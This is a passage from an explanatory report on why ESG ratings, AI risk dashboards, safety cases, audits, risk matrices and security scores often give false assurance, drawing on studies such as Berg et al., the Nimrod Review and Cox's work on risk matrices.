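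Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 99%. Berg and colleagues calculated this figure, for illustration, from a 1998 study by replacing the letter grades with whole numbers, which treats the steps between grades as equal. The contrast with ESG ratings is far too large for this assumption to matter much. They explain the contrast by noting that credit raters all try to predict the same fairly well-defined event, while ESG raters also have to decide what good performance means.

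Agreement among raters does not prove accuracy, though. Credit raters can all be wrong together, and critics often call their ratings inaccurate. But credit raters can eventually check their ratings against which borrowers failed to repay, while ESG raters have no single event of that kind to learn from.

### Scope, measurement and weights

Berg and colleagues examined three possible sources of the disagreement. Two raters may differ in *scope*, covering different topics, for example if only one of them considers lobbying. They may differ in *measurement*, using different indicators for the same topic, so that one judges labor practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of lawsuits from workers. Or they may agree on the facts but differ in *weights*, the importance they give each topic.

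To separate these, the researchers sorted the 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, corruption and product safety, and averaged each rater's indicators within each category. They then estimated how much weight each rater gave to each category. Ratings rebuilt from these estimates accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the published ratings. For each pair of raters, the researchers attributed to scope any difference that came from categories only one rater covered. They recalculated the shared categories with identical weights for both raters, so any remaining difference had to come from measurement. They attributed the rest of the disagreement to weights.

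On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. These shares varied a good deal between pairs of raters. KLD and MSCI, which had the same owner and probably used similar data, differed mainly in scope (81%). Moody's ESG and Refinitiv covered much the same topics and differed mainly in measurement (79%).

The split between scope and measurement depends on how broadly the researchers drew their categories. "Supply chain" is one category, for example, but two raters may look at quite different things within it. If the researchers had compared only identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have counted as scope. When they used broader categories from an accounting standards body, measurement's share rose to 60%. With another statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement. The 56% is therefore a rough estimate, but weights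 played a minor part under every method.

The ESG results suggest that a committee designing an AI risk tool should spend more time on how a firm arrived at a 4 for testing, and whether another assessor would have given it a 2, than on whether security should count for 25% or 40%. The debate over percentages can easily take up a whole meeting, though they do matter when there are only four areas and one score is terrible.

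Some of the disagreement is hard to explain as a difference of opinion. Whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board is public record, yet the raters' scores on this point had a correlation of only 0.59. On a few topics the correlation was negative. For example, companies that Sustainalytics scored well on lobbying tended to score badly with Moody's ESG.

The researchers found that agreement was generally better on broad scores than on narrow ones. The average correlation was 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, compared with 0.53 for the environment overall. This may be because errors in the separate categories partly cancel out, which is the best argument for averaging. The pattern also means that the detailed scores beneath an ESG score may be less reliable than the score itself.

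### The rater effect

A company that scored well with a rater in one category also tended to score well with that rater in others. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, known in psychology as the halo effect. The company and the category together explained 47% of the variation in category scores. Including which rater was judging the company raised this to 62%, so the rater effect accounts for about 15% of the variation.

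One possible reason is that analysts specialize in companies rather than topics, so an analyst who admires a company may give it the benefit of the doubt on every topic. Another explanation, which came up in the researchers' discussions with S&P Global, is that some raters will not give a company a good score on a topic if it leaves the relevant question blank, however well it performs. A company that fills in questionnaires diligently would then score well across topics with those raters, and part of its high score would reflect the size of its reporting department.

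Because of the rater effect, a row of good scores is weaker evidence than it looks. If one manager at the invented firm filled in the whole form, the two 5s and the 4 may reflect a single favorable impression. The 1 for security is more informative, because the manager gave it despite that impression. Having a different person score each area would take little effort and reduce the problem.

### Whether the scores track later conduct

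Raters can disagree and still be useful if their scores help investors predict how companies will behave. Marshall and colleagues tested whether environmental scores from eight data providers, covering 2002 to 2020, predicted three outcomes for US companies. These were enforcement actions involving the Environmental Protection Agency, environmental lawsuits and releases of toxic chemicals. No provider's scores consistently predicted these outcomes. The scores were no more informative for companies that disclosed more, which suggests that better reporting alone would not fix them.

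Sharp downgrades by RepRisk, KLD, Sustainalytics or S&P Trucost helped predict a company's later environmental record, but large upgrades were at best an inconsistent guide. RepRisk's ratings were also the quickest to reflect what companies had already done, probably because RepRisk tracks reported incidents every day instead of waiting for companies to describe themselves.

The outcomes are imperfect too. Enforcement actions occurred in only 2% of the yearly company records and lawsuits in 0.8%, and such rare events are hard to predict. Both also depend on someone noticing the pollution and acting on it.

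*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) found the same difference between good and bad marks in KLD's ratings, which listed environmental "strengths" and "concerns" separately. Companies with more concerns later had slightly more pollution and more regulatory violations, but strengths did not accurately predict either.

Yet academic researchers have usually turned KLD's lists into a single score by subtracting the number of concerns from the number of strengths. A company with six strengths and five concerns then gets the same score as a company with one strength and no concerns. This is the compensation problem again, and it mixes the more informative half of the data with the less informative half. In a self-assessment, it makes sense to take an admitted weakness seriously and to ask for evidence of a claimed strength.

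ESG ratings perform better in studies that use news coverage as the outcome. *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News* (Serafeim and Yoon, 2020) found that the consensus of several ratings predicted later ESG news about a company, though less well when the raters disagreed strongly. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study used a large sample of daily news about thousands of companies and ratings from three major providers. *Do ESG Ratings and Violation Records Complement or Substitute Each Other*, a student thesis and so weaker evidence, also links higher ratings to fewer negative stories about US companies. It found that records of past violations added information that the ratings did not contain.

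News coverage is a less direct measure of harm than chemical releases. A good communications department can improve both the coverage and the rating, and raters also read the news. Still, these results make it hard to argue that the scores are worthless. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) also finds useful information in the scores, especially about stock returns. That information helps investors, but it is little evidence of whether rivers are cleaner.

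There is also evidence that companies can raise their scores without behaving better. Cornaggia's *ESG Ratings Management* isolates the part of companies' scores that followed the weights a rater gave to its criteria. If companies had earned this part through real improvements, they should have had fewer damaging incidents in the press, but they did not, either in the same month or over the following year. This fits the suspicion that companies concentrate on whatever counts most toward the score. Publishing the weights helps readers understand a score, but it also shows companies which criteria to concentrate on.

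### The raters' reply

Raters can answer that critics are testing them on something they never promised. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that raters aim to give a broad picture and do not claim to predict any particular environmental outcome. Some ESG ratings assess financial risk to the company, and others assess the company's effect on the world. For a water bottler, a risk rating would cover how a drought could affect its profits, while an impact rating would cover how the company affects the local water supply.

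A company's ESG rating can improve even after its emissions have risen. McDonald's produced 54 million tons of carbon emissions in 2019, about 7% more than four years earlier. MSCI later upgraded the company and cited its environmental practices. If the rating measures financial risk to the company, and the extra emissions cost McDonald's little, the upgrade could be reasonable. But a saver who bought a "sustainable" fund because of such ratings might have expected them to measure environmental impact.

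The reply explains why a good score may be compatible with heavy pollution and why two competent raters may disagree, but not why they disagree about who chairs the board. It also only partly answers the findings on lawsuits and enforcement, because these cost companies money, although a penalty for serious local damage may be trivial to a multinational.

AI risk scores have the same ambiguity. The invented firm's poor security threatens both the firm and its customers, so a score for either kind of risk ought to reflect it. But a biased hiring tool can harm applicants while posing little legal risk to its vendor, because rejected applicants may never find out why they were rejected and so never sue. A tool that reports "low risk" should state whose risk is low.

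### What the EU now makes raters disclose

*Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which has applied since July 2, 2026, requires an ESG rater operating in the EU to tell the public whether a rating assesses risks to the company, the company's impacts, or both, and in what proportion. If the rating combines environmental, social and governance scores, the rater must publish the weight of each and explain how it chose the weights. It must describe its data sources and how it estimates missing data, and state whether the result is absolute or relative. It must also disclose the limitations of its data and methods and state clearly that the rating is its own opinion.

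Customers and rated companies get more detail. Where a rating combines environmental, social and governance results, the rater must show them each result separately, so the total can no longer completely hide a very low score in one area. It must also tell them where it used industry averages to fill gaps and whether anyone had given assurance on the underlying data. Before issuing a first rating, it must give the company at least two full working days' notice, so that the company can point out factual errors.

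The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/871* (2026) requires ESG raters to explain any limits on the availability, consistency, completeness, timeliness and accuracy of their information, and any limits that come from using assumptions, stand-in measures and estimates. All raters must present their public disclosures in the same order, which makes two products easier to compare. The Commission published these rules on July 28, 2026, but they apply retroactively from July 2, according to *EU ESG Ratings Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Linklaters. Raters already working in the EU generally had until November 2 to apply for authorization, and those that met the deadlines may keep operating while ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, decides on their applications.

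These duties address several hidden assumptions in a combined score, but they do not make the raters agree. The weights are the easiest item to publish, but Berg and colleagues found that they cause the least disagreement. The rules on data sources and estimates matter more because they concern measurement. Even under those rules, raters can withhold trade secrets, and they don't have to show that their scores predict anything.

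EU lawmakers could have imposed a common method instead. Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose standardized ratings, arguing that standardization would lock in an imperfect measure, invite companies to manipulate it and remove the incentive to find a better one. That seems right while nobody can show which method works best, although it leaves investors to compare the ratings themselves. By January 2, 2029, the Commission must evaluate whether the regulation has improved the quality of the ratings and reduced the use of misleading ones.

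The regulation does not cover what a company publishes about its own sustainability. It therefore does not require a manufacturer that gives itself a green score to disclose the weights, the gaps or the lowest result, although a professional rater scoring the same company must now explain much of this.

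## Showing the result to managers: how dashboards change the perception of risk

Managers often see a self-assessment only as a page of coloured boxes, which they discuss for a few minutes before deciding where to spend money or whether to launch a product. A green box should reassure them only if a badly run system would probably have received a different colour, but many tools rate badly run systems green too.

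### What a green result should do to belief

Suppose a company has 1,000 AI systems and 300 of them are sound, with controls that work. The company's self-assessment dashboard shows green for 95% of the sound systems, or 285. It also shows green for 80% of the 700 unsound systems, or 560, perhaps because their teams have the right policies and answer the questions generously. Only 285 of the 845 green systems are sound, so a green system has a 34% chance of being sound. Without the dashboard, a manager would have put the chance at 30%.

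A stricter tool might show green for the same 285 sound systems but for only 140 (20%) of the unsound ones. A system with a green box would then have a 67% chance of being sound (285 ÷ 425).

| | Lenient tool | Strict tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sound systems shown as green (of 300) | 285 | 285 |
| Unsound systems shown as green (of 700) | 560 | 140 |
| Chance that a green system is sound | 34% | 67% |
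| Chance that a red system is sound | 10% | 3% |

Both tools pass 95% of sound systems, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either one that way. A buyer needs to know how often unsound systems pass. By Bayes' theorem, a green result multiplies the odds that a system is sound by the share of sound systems that get green divided by the share of unsound systems that do. The odds start at 30 to 70. A green result from the lenient tool multiplies them by 95/80, or about 1.2, and one from the strict tool by 95/20, or 4.75. For a green result to mean a 90% chance that the system is sound, no more than about 4.5% of unsound systems could get one.

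Red boxes are more informative than green ones when the tool is lenient. A red box cuts the chance that the rated item is sound from 30% to 10%, because a team has little reason to report a weakness that doesn't exist. In KLD's ESG ratings, too, a company's "concerns" predicted its later conduct better than its "strengths" did.

A long row of green boxes is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the lenient tool gave one system ten green results with independent errors, the chance that the system was sound would rise only to about 70%, hardly more than after a single green result from the strict tool. In practice the errors are usually related, because the same manager answers most of the questions.

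Philosophers call a belief *sensitive* if the person would not hold it if it were false (Gardiner and Zaharatos, 2022, *The safe, the sensitive, and the severely tested*). The lenient tool does not give managers sensitive beliefs, because a manager who trusts every green box will be wrong about 80% of the unsound systems.

Organizations seldom know how often their dashboards show an unsound system as green. They could estimate this by checking what colour each system with a serious fault had the month before the fault was discovered. The sample would be small and would miss faults that nobody has found, but even a rough estimate would be more useful to a board than a more precise score.

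### Probative blindness

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes safety activities that reassure people even when this is unwarranted. "Probative" means having value as proof, and an activity is probatively blind if it makes people more confident without telling them much about whether the system is safe. Rae and Alexander find the problem both in past accidents and in everyday safety work.

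For example, a company might hold a risk review before each product launch. The team presents its dashboard, and the managers ask a few questions and approve the launch, as they have every launch for five years. If nothing on the dashboard could have led them to stop the launch, the review gave them no evidence about the product, but they still leave the meeting feeling that someone has looked into the risks.

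A review that has approved every product may still work, though, just as a smoke alarm may work even if it has never sounded in a house that has never had a fire. A company can test its review by submitting a product with a known flaw. A simpler test is to ask the managers beforehand which answer would make them delay the launch. If they can't name one, they should expect to learn nothing from the review, although it may still help train staff or meet a legal duty.

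Incident counts can have the same fault. If even badly run systems have a serious incident only once in 20 years, 95% of them will get through any given year without one, and a green box for "no incidents" will be almost no evidence that a system is well run. In *Now playing*, a chapter on what he calls safety theater, Dekker (2025) links overconfidence in incident-free figures to secrecy about risks.

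More analysis can add to false confidence. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), Rae and Alexander point out that using experts, combining several opinions and following a formal technique all increase people's confidence in a safety analysis, and they question when such judgments are valid. In *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) asked football fans to predict the results of games and found that as the fans received more statistics, their confidence rose more than their accuracy. A board that gets a 40-page dashboard instead of a four-page one might react in the same way, although directors may differ from football fans.

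### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The government commissioned an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. Much of its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concerned the aircraft's safety case, a document that is supposed to identify a system's dangers and show that they are under control.

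The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the safety case, and a project team in the Ministry of Defence finished it in 2005. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team didn't read them carefully, and it later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable".

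Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The warning was in the reports, but the people in the room relied on the presentation. A manager who looks at a dashboard without reading the answers behind it is in much the same position.

The safety case was unlikely to change anyone's mind, because the Nimrod had flown for 30 years and most of those involved already assumed it was safe. The review concluded that this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise, and that a competent one would have prevented the accident. The people best placed to challenge the document worked at the base that flew and maintained the aircraft, and almost none of them knew it existed.

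Probative blindness explains only part of the failure. BAE's concealment was deliberate, and a supplier can mislead even a customer that is willing to change its mind. The review was also written with hindsight, which makes one hazard stand out from a list more than it may have in 2004. But even without hindsight, an adviser should know to read a report before signing it off.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. The review recommended calling them "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of arguing that the aircraft was safe. It also recommended giving front-line staff a major role in writing them. The British military kept the old name, but its Military Aviation Authority teaches the lesson in *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual with a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

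### What safety audits find and fix

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, looked for audit failures in 44 reports on major accidents. They collected passages in which investigators described what an audit could have done but didn't, and sorted them into nine kinds of failure. Some audits misjudged how serious a threat was, or did too little about a known problem that was getting worse. Others concentrated on paperwork instead of operations. The researchers also describe audits "failing silently", where auditors missed a threat while praising the organization's performance.

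An audit that fails silently is worse than no audit, because managers who have just received praise are less likely to look for problems. But every organization in the sample had an accident, so the study can't show how often audits fail, and it leaves out accidents that good audits prevented. It also relies on investigators' views of what an audit would have achieved, which nobody can test.

*Audit masquerade*, by the same researchers, examined 327 corrective actions, or fixes that auditors told organizations to make, which avoids the problem of looking only at accidents. The Safety of Work, a podcast on which Hutchinson discussed the research, describes the link between audits and physical safety improvements as weak. For instance, an auditor might ask a site to update its ladder inspection form without anyone replacing a broken ladder. When asked whether audits improve safety, Hutchinson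 answered, "Possibly, but it depends."

A dashboard that reports "92% of audit actions closed" counts correcting a form the same as fixing a ladder. Correcting a form can matter, since a missing inspection record may be the first sign that inspections have stopped. But managers would learn more from the number of actions that changed equipment, staffing or the way people work.

### Two theories of why organizations keep such systems

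*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), an influential sociology article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, offers an explanation for why so many organizations pay for these activities even if they reveal little. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal procedures because regulators, funders and the public expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Following the procedures strictly could get in the way, so organizations keep them separate from what staff do every day, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In schools, for example, officials may check teachers' credentials carefully but seldom watch them teach. Everyone assumes in good faith that colleagues are doing their jobs, partly because close inspection might show otherwise.

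On this account, a company could maintain an AI risk dashboard for years while its engineers never look at it, and nobody would have to lie. The compliance staff update the dashboard, the engineers build the product, and the board sees evidence of a modern company. Edelman's idea of symbolic compliance, discussed earlier in connection with impact assessments, grew out of this tradition.

The 1977 article is mostly theory, but later research found clear cases of decoupling. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied large US companies that announced plans to buy back their own shares. Some never bought any back, and this was more likely where the chief executive had more power over the board.

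However, procedures don't always stay separate from the work. Tim Hallett spent two years in an American elementary school for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). Teachers there had long been able to largely ignore the school's accountability rules, until a new principal enforced them. The rules then changed daily work a great deal, and the teachers fought them bitterly. A neglected dashboard could similarly become important suddenly if a new executive ties bonuses to it.

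Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), drawing mainly on Britain. In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors could not inspect all the teaching or surgery, so they checked whether the organization had a system for checking itself. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" that mainly reassured people who could not see the work. Organizations also had to make themselves auditable by producing records and targets. In some places this paperwork had little effect on the work, as Meyer and Rowan would expect, but in others it changed the work, and staff began to do what the auditors could count.

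The two outcomes call for different remedies. If engineers ignore the dashboard, managers need to connect it to the engineers' work. If engineers already spend their days turning boxes green, connecting the dashboard more closely to their work would make things worse. A manager can get some idea of which problem the company has by asking engineers when they last changed a product because of the dashboard, and whether the change made the product safer.

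Power's theory is hard to disprove because it can explain a clean audit as producing comfort and an audit that exposes a scandal as restoring comfort once someone is fired. Power also applied the word "audit" so broadly that it covers kinds of inspection and measurement that may work quite differently. And comfort can be justified, as when a passenger relaxes because a competent engineer has inspected the aircraft. The theory is more useful as a warning about what people may want from a check than as evidence that a particular check is empty. HSSIB, which investigates safety in England's health service, has taken up this warning. Its *Culture follows structure* says assurance should check honestly whether controls work, "not to produce comfort".

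### What a risk matrix hides

Many dashboards include a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The cells are coloured, usually from green for low risk to red for high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that these grids can mislead even when everyone who fills them in is honest and accurate.

Suppose a company's matrix rates a yearly likelihood below 10% as "low" and one from 10% to 50% as "medium". It rates losses between $100,000 and $1 million as "moderate". A moderate loss is green if its likelihood is low and amber if its likelihood is medium.

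| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss | Average yearly loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $900,000 | $81,000 | Green |
| B | 11% | $110,000 | $12,100 | Amber |
| C | 49% | $990,000 | $485,100 | Amber |

Risk A costs almost seven times as much as risk B on average, but the matrix ranks it lower. Risks B and C have the same colour, although C costs 40 times as much as B. Cox called this second fault range compression. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

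Matrices misrank risks more often when the likely events are mild and the severe ones rare, which is common. Cox showed that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", meaning a manager would do better choosing at random. The colours also don't show what each fix would cost or how much risk it would remove, so a manager can't tell from them how to spend a budget. Halving risk A would save about $40,500 a year on average without changing its colour, while eliminating risk B would remove an amber risk but save only $12,100.

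Uncertain harm is even harder to rate. If an AI system that screens loan applications fails, it might embarrass the bank for a day or wrongly reject thousands of people. One assessor will rate the typical case and another the worst case, so they may give the same risk opposite colours even though they agree on the facts.

Defenders of the matrix can reply that average loss is not the only sensible measure. A small company might worry more about a rare loss that would bankrupt it than about frequent small ones, and a well-designed matrix can give rare disasters more weight. Often nobody has figures as precise as those in the table, and drawing the grid at least gets people to discuss what could go wrong. Cox recommended caution and a clear explanation of the judgments behind the colours, not a ban. He also proposed design rules, such as that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every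 risk in a green one. The example above doesn't break that rule, which shows how much error can remain even in a careful design.

A company that has figures for likelihood and loss should simply show them. If it only has rough guesses, it can use the matrix to start a discussion but shouldn't use it to rank risks that fall close together.

### How people read colours, grades and single numbers

Most experiments on this question have used students or members of the public. Board members know more about their own company, have more at stake and can question the staff, so they may react differently. Hardly anyone has run a controlled experiment on real boards looking at their own risks.

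In *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?*, Proto, Recchia, Dryhurst and Freeman (2023) tested their suspicion that people care more about reducing a risk when the reduction moves it into a different colour. In two randomized studies, participants chose between risk reductions or said how much they would pay for them. The studies found preliminary evidence that people valued crossing a colour boundary, even though crossing it doesn't in itself make anyone safer. The effect appeared only, or more strongly, in people who were good with numbers. Executives are probably better with numbers than the average person, so this is a reason to worry about boards, though it doesn't prove how they behave.

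Sutherland and colleagues, from the same research group, had earlier run two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2022) reports that a matrix was not always better than plain text. People understood the matrix better when its labels made clear that the steps on the scale were unequal (for example, that each level was ten times as likely as the one before), which is an easy change for designers to make.

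In March 2016, the research firm Morningstar began rating more than 20,000 mutual funds for sustainability, from one globe (worst) to five (best). In *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (2019), Samuel Hartzmark and Abigail Sussman estimated that more than $24 billion flowed into the five-globe funds and more than $12 billion out of the one-globe funds. Morningstar also published more detailed scores, but investors mostly responded to the globes. In a separate experiment, people expected funds with more globes to perform better financially, though Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that they did. Participants took a sustainability rating as evidence of financial performance, much as a buyer might take a good governance score as proof that a product is secure.

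The layout of a dashboard can also determine what managers compare. In *The Balanced Scorecard* (2000), Marlys Lipe and Steven Salterio gave 58 MBA students reports on two divisions of a clothing company. Some measures covered both divisions and others only one, and the students judged the division managers almost entirely on the shared measures. In an AI dashboard, this would favour general items such as "staff trained" over the one measure that matters for a particular product, such as how often a medical chatbot misses an emergency. Later experiments suggest that training helps. Students who had learned to design such scorecards used both kinds of measure, though they still gave more weight to the shared ones.

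Some warnings about colour rest on experience rather than experiments. Haddon-Cave repeats the safety engineer Tim Kelly's complaint that complicated coloured diagrams dazzle people and give their makers and viewers "a warm sense of over-confidence". Both men have seen many safety cases, but neither tested whether people would be less confident without the diagrams.

The choice of thresholds can encourage a similar mistake. Lamar University's *NAS Safety Culture Toolkit SEMS Audit Job Aid*, a guide for reviewing safety audits in the offshore industry, shows green for scores above 85%, yellow for 70% to 85% and red below that. Green means that most items appear to be in good practice, which is accurate for a score of 86%, but the remaining 14% could include the valve that prevents an explosion. NHS Providers' *Culture and problem sensing*, written for leaders of English health services, warns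 against taking comfort in getting most things right when a significant minority go wrong.

### When dashboards help

Managers without a dashboard still have to divide their attention, and may give it to whoever complains loudest. Some of the best evidence that showing people their results can help comes from medicine. In *Audit and Feedback* (2012), Noah Ivers and colleagues reviewed 140 randomized trials in which health workers received summaries of their own performance, such as how often they had prescribed a recommended drug. The typical improvement in following recommended practice was 4.3 percentage points, but results varied widely, and a quarter of the comparisons showed almost no gain. Feedback seemed to work better when performance was poor to begin with, when a supervisor or colleague delivered it more than once, and when it came with clear targets and a plan.

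These trials are strong evidence against the view that measurement is only ritual. But most of them measured specific actions countable from records, such as prescriptions. A dashboard built on managers' opinions of their own maturity might work less well.

In 2009 the US government launched the IT Dashboard, a public website showing the cost, schedule and risk rating of major federal technology projects, and used it to decide where to spend money. The White House budget office held review meetings about troubled projects, which led agencies to speed up, cut back or cancel some of them. The budget office reported in 2011 that the meetings had saved almost $4 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, could not confirm the figure because the budget office did not provide documents showing that it had checked the savings.

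The risk ratings on the site came from the agencies' own chief information officers. In *IT Dashboard* (2016), the GAO assessed 95 projects itself and found more risk than the officers' ratings showed in 60 cases, the same risk in 22 and less in 13. The dashboard would have helped an official find some troubled projects, but a green rating was not a good reason to skip checking a project.

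## Checking the answers independently, and why checks also fail

The GAO could show how far the federal dashboard's ratings were off because it assessed 95 projects itself. Few buyers can do that for every supplier, but cheaper checks exist, and a buyer can learn a lot by testing ten answers. Independent checks also fail, often because the company being checked chose the checker, supplied the conclusions or decided whether a check was needed.

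### Four ways to check an answer

Suppose a software vendor answers yes to "Do you close the accounts of departing employees within a day?" The easiest check is to ask for records, such as the written procedure and the log of closed accounts. This takes a buyer an hour or so and exposes vendors that have no records. But the vendor picks what to send, and the log omits any accounts that nobody remembered to close.

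Testing a random sample takes longer. The checker could draw ten names from the payroll list of people who left last year and look up when the vendor closed each account. Starting from payroll is important because a forgotten account will be missing from the security team's log, but its owner will still be on the payroll list.

A checker can also inspect the system directly or attack it, for instance by hiring testers to try old passwords, so the result doesn't depend on what anyone at the vendor wrote down. Specialists are expensive, though, and if they can't break in within a week, a more patient attacker still might. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes a method in which assessors interview people in each role, from managers to users, and examine the data, models and test results. The researchers tried it on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates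 housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They rightly call the evidence early, since it comes from two systems and six interviews with experts.

The slowest check is to compare scores with later incidents, which tests the questions as well as the answers. If vendors with high scores suffer as many break-ins as vendors with low ones, the form may cover the wrong things even if everyone answered truthfully. This comparison takes years and needs records from hundreds of companies, so an insurer or a government can do it but a single buyer can't.

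### What a small sample can show

If a share *p* of the "yes" answers is wrong and a checker tests *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if 20% of the answers are wrong and the checker tests ten, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance of finding at least one error is about 89%.

| Answers checked | Chance of finding an error if 20% are wrong | Chance of finding an error if 5% are wrong | Highest error rate still plausible if the checker finds none |
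|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 14% |
| 60 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 5% |

The last column uses 95% confidence, meaning that at the error rate shown, only 5% of samples would contain no errors. A buyer who checks 20 answers and finds nothing wrong can rule out a form full of false answers, but up to about 14% of the answers could still be wrong. Saying "we verified the questionnaire" would therefore overstate the result.

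A buyer needs hardly any more checks for a 300-question form than for a 60-question one. The formula assumes a very long form and gives ten checks an 89% chance of finding an error. On a form with only 60 "yes" answers, 12 of them wrong, the chance is 91%.

Random samples are poor at finding a single crucial error. If a defense contractor falsely claims to meet one of the 110 security requirements, checking ten at random has a 9% chance of finding the false claim, even if the requirement is one as important as two-step login. It makes sense to check the few most important answers every time and sample the rest.

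The calculation also assumes that the checker recognizes every wrong answer. If a checker spots only half of them, the chance of finding an error in ten tests falls from 89% to 65%. The vendor must not choose the sample or know in advance which answers are in it, but it should know that there will be a sample, since people answer more carefully when they expect to be checked.

### Whether security scores predict break-ins

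Insurance brokers can compare answers with incidents because they hold both their clients' questionnaires and their later claims. Marsh McLennan, one of the largest brokers, did this for clients in the United States and Canada in *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023). Clients that said they used automated tools to apply secure settings across their systems were almost six times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't. Clients with two-step login were only 1.4 times less likely to have one, and two-step login helped only where they used it for all sensitive data, remote logins and administrator accounts. A form that gives half marks for "yes for some systems" may therefore give credit for very little protection.

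So answers to some specific questions do seem to predict incidents. But Marsh McLennan, which paid for the study, sells insurance and security advice, so it benefits if clients take questionnaires seriously. Companies that automate their settings are probably better run in other ways too, which would exaggerate the effect. Insurance applicants also have an unusually good reason to be truthful, because they can lose their coverage, while a vendor that exaggerates on a sales questionnaire seldom faces anything comparable. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because the customer had wrongly said it used two-step login for administrators, and the customer agreed to give up the policy.

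Security rating firms score companies by scanning their internet-facing systems for signs of trouble, such as missing updates or infected computers, rather than by using questionnaires. In 2022 Marsh McLennan compared its incident records with data from the rating firm Bitsight on about 365,000 organizations, and found that 14 of Bitsight's measures were significantly correlated with incidents. Bitsight sells the ratings and took part in the study, and both partners had an interest in a positive result.

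Academic researchers have also found that outside scans can help predict security incidents. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues used 258 outside measurements to predict which organizations would appear in public incident reports. Their method correctly flagged 90% of the organizations that later appeared and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. US government agencies funded the work, but one of the researchers, Mingyan Liu, had co-founded a company that sold such predictions.

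Those figures make the method sound more reliable than it would be in use, because incidents are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 companies have a reported incident in a given year. The method would flag 90 of them, but also 990 of the other 9,900, so 11 of every 12 flagged companies would have no reported incident. A flagged company would still be about eight times as likely as the average company to have one, so the flag would be a great help in deciding whom to check first, but a weak basis for dropping a supplier.

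The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme uses both methods. For the basic certificate, a company answers questions about five kinds of control, including firewalls and security updates, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems. The government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports that organizations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. The government runs the scheme and commissioned the evaluation, and the figure comes from insurance data, not an experiment. Companies that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with, so the certificate itself probably accounts for only part of the 92%. Even a much smaller effect would be worth the few hundred pounds a small firm pays.

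Comparisons like these can also make good security look bad. *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) discusses studies in which organizations with more security measures had more incidents. Large banks buy more protection because more criminals attack them, and a company that monitors its network notices break-ins that others miss. The evidence is therefore better for answering narrow questions about specific controls than for supporting an overall maturity score. People who sell scores, insurance or certificates also produced much of this evidence.

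### The auditors in Gujarat

Most outside checks depend on somebody hiring the checker. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and found large differences in who selects the auditor, who pays and what the auditor may see. They argue that AI policy has largely ignored these choices. An experiment with factories in western India shows how much these choices can matter.

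In Gujarat, India, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, and could hire a different one the next year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years to test another arrangement at 473 plants, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

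About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants soon afterwards. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

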